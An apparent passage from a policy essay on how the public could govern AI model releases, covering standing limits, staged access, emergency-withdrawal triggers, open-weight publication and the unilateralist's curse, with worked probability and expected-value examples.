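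According to Reporter.gr, an OpenAI spokesperson said that governments have an important role in setting strong safety standards and that policies should apply to the whole industry. If a government had already set such a standard, OpenAI would still have run the tests, but the public could have compared the results with it.

### Which decisions the public can make in time

A public body needs time to deliberate, and some release decisions allow much more of it than others.

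| Decision | Time available | Can the developer undo it? | What the public could settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing limit | Months or years | Yes | The limit itself |
| Staged access | Weeks for each stage | Mostly | The conditions for admitting more users |
| Emergency withdrawal | Minutes or days | Yes | What triggers it and who may order it |
| Open-weight release | As long as the developer can wait | No | Whether and when anyone may publish the weights |

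An assembly is best suited to setting standing limits, because its members can hear evidence before anyone has a finished model to sell. A referendum could also choose between two or three limits, as long as they differ only in how much risk they allow. Either way, the limit should have an expiry date, since the number of attackers and the strength of society's defences will change.

Staged access lets a developer admit a small group of users first and learn from what happens. If 10,000 people each have ten conversations a day, they have three million in a month, which is enough for the calculation above if nothing goes wrong. If monitors notice only half of the failures, the developer needs two months with no failures noticed. In either case the developer learns little about attackers, who may not be among the first users or may wait until everyone has access. An assembly could set the conditions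 for each stage and leave officials to check whether the developer has met them.

No assembly or referendum could decide on an emergency withdrawal, but the public can choose the trigger in advance. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a week and the accepted failure rate is one in a million, or about ten failures a week. If 20 failures in a week trigger a withdrawal, a model failing at the accepted rate has a 0.3% chance of causing a false alarm in any given week. But if its failure rate doubles, officials have only a 53% chance of noticing that week. Lowering the trigger to 16 raises that chance to 84%, but it also raises the weekly chance of a false alarm to 5%. A false alarm might cut off hospitals that rely on the model, so people who depend on it should help choose the trigger.

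A developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after people have copied it, and can't rely on built-in safeguards either. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge work in most situations, but that people can recover the knowledge with clever requests or further training. The last chance to control the model is therefore before publication.

Delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile if the developer would learn enough in the meantime. Suppose that publishing a model now instead of in a year would bring extra benefits worth 10, and that there is a 5% chance the model has an undiscovered ability that would do harm worth 400. The expected harm is 20. If a year of use on the developer's own servers would be certain to reveal the ability, waiting would forgo benefits worth 10 but avoid expected harm of 20. If the year had only a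 one in three chance of revealing it, waiting would avoid expected harm of less than 7, and the developer might as well publish now, assuming the long-term benefits justify publishing at all.

One developer's decision to publish also binds everyone else, including developers who decided against it. Suppose ten developers have similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe enough. The chance that at least one publishes is 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Even careful, well-meaning developers will together publish too much if each acts on its own judgement.

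A shared rule would reduce the problem, but experts disagree about whether open models need a separate one. Private-sector respondents to the OECD survey tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while other respondents tended to support them (0.52). Opponents can reasonably say that researchers can inspect open models and that people in poorer countries can use them without depending on a foreign company. They can also ask how much an open model adds to what criminals can already get from closed models or a search engine.

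These benefits justify publishing many models, but they don't require letting each developer decide alone. A society could require broad agreement before anyone publishes the most capable models, for example through the voting rule under which four of the five groups must consent to a lower safety level. A national rule still wouldn't stop a developer abroad from publishing a model that could reach the same criminals within hours.
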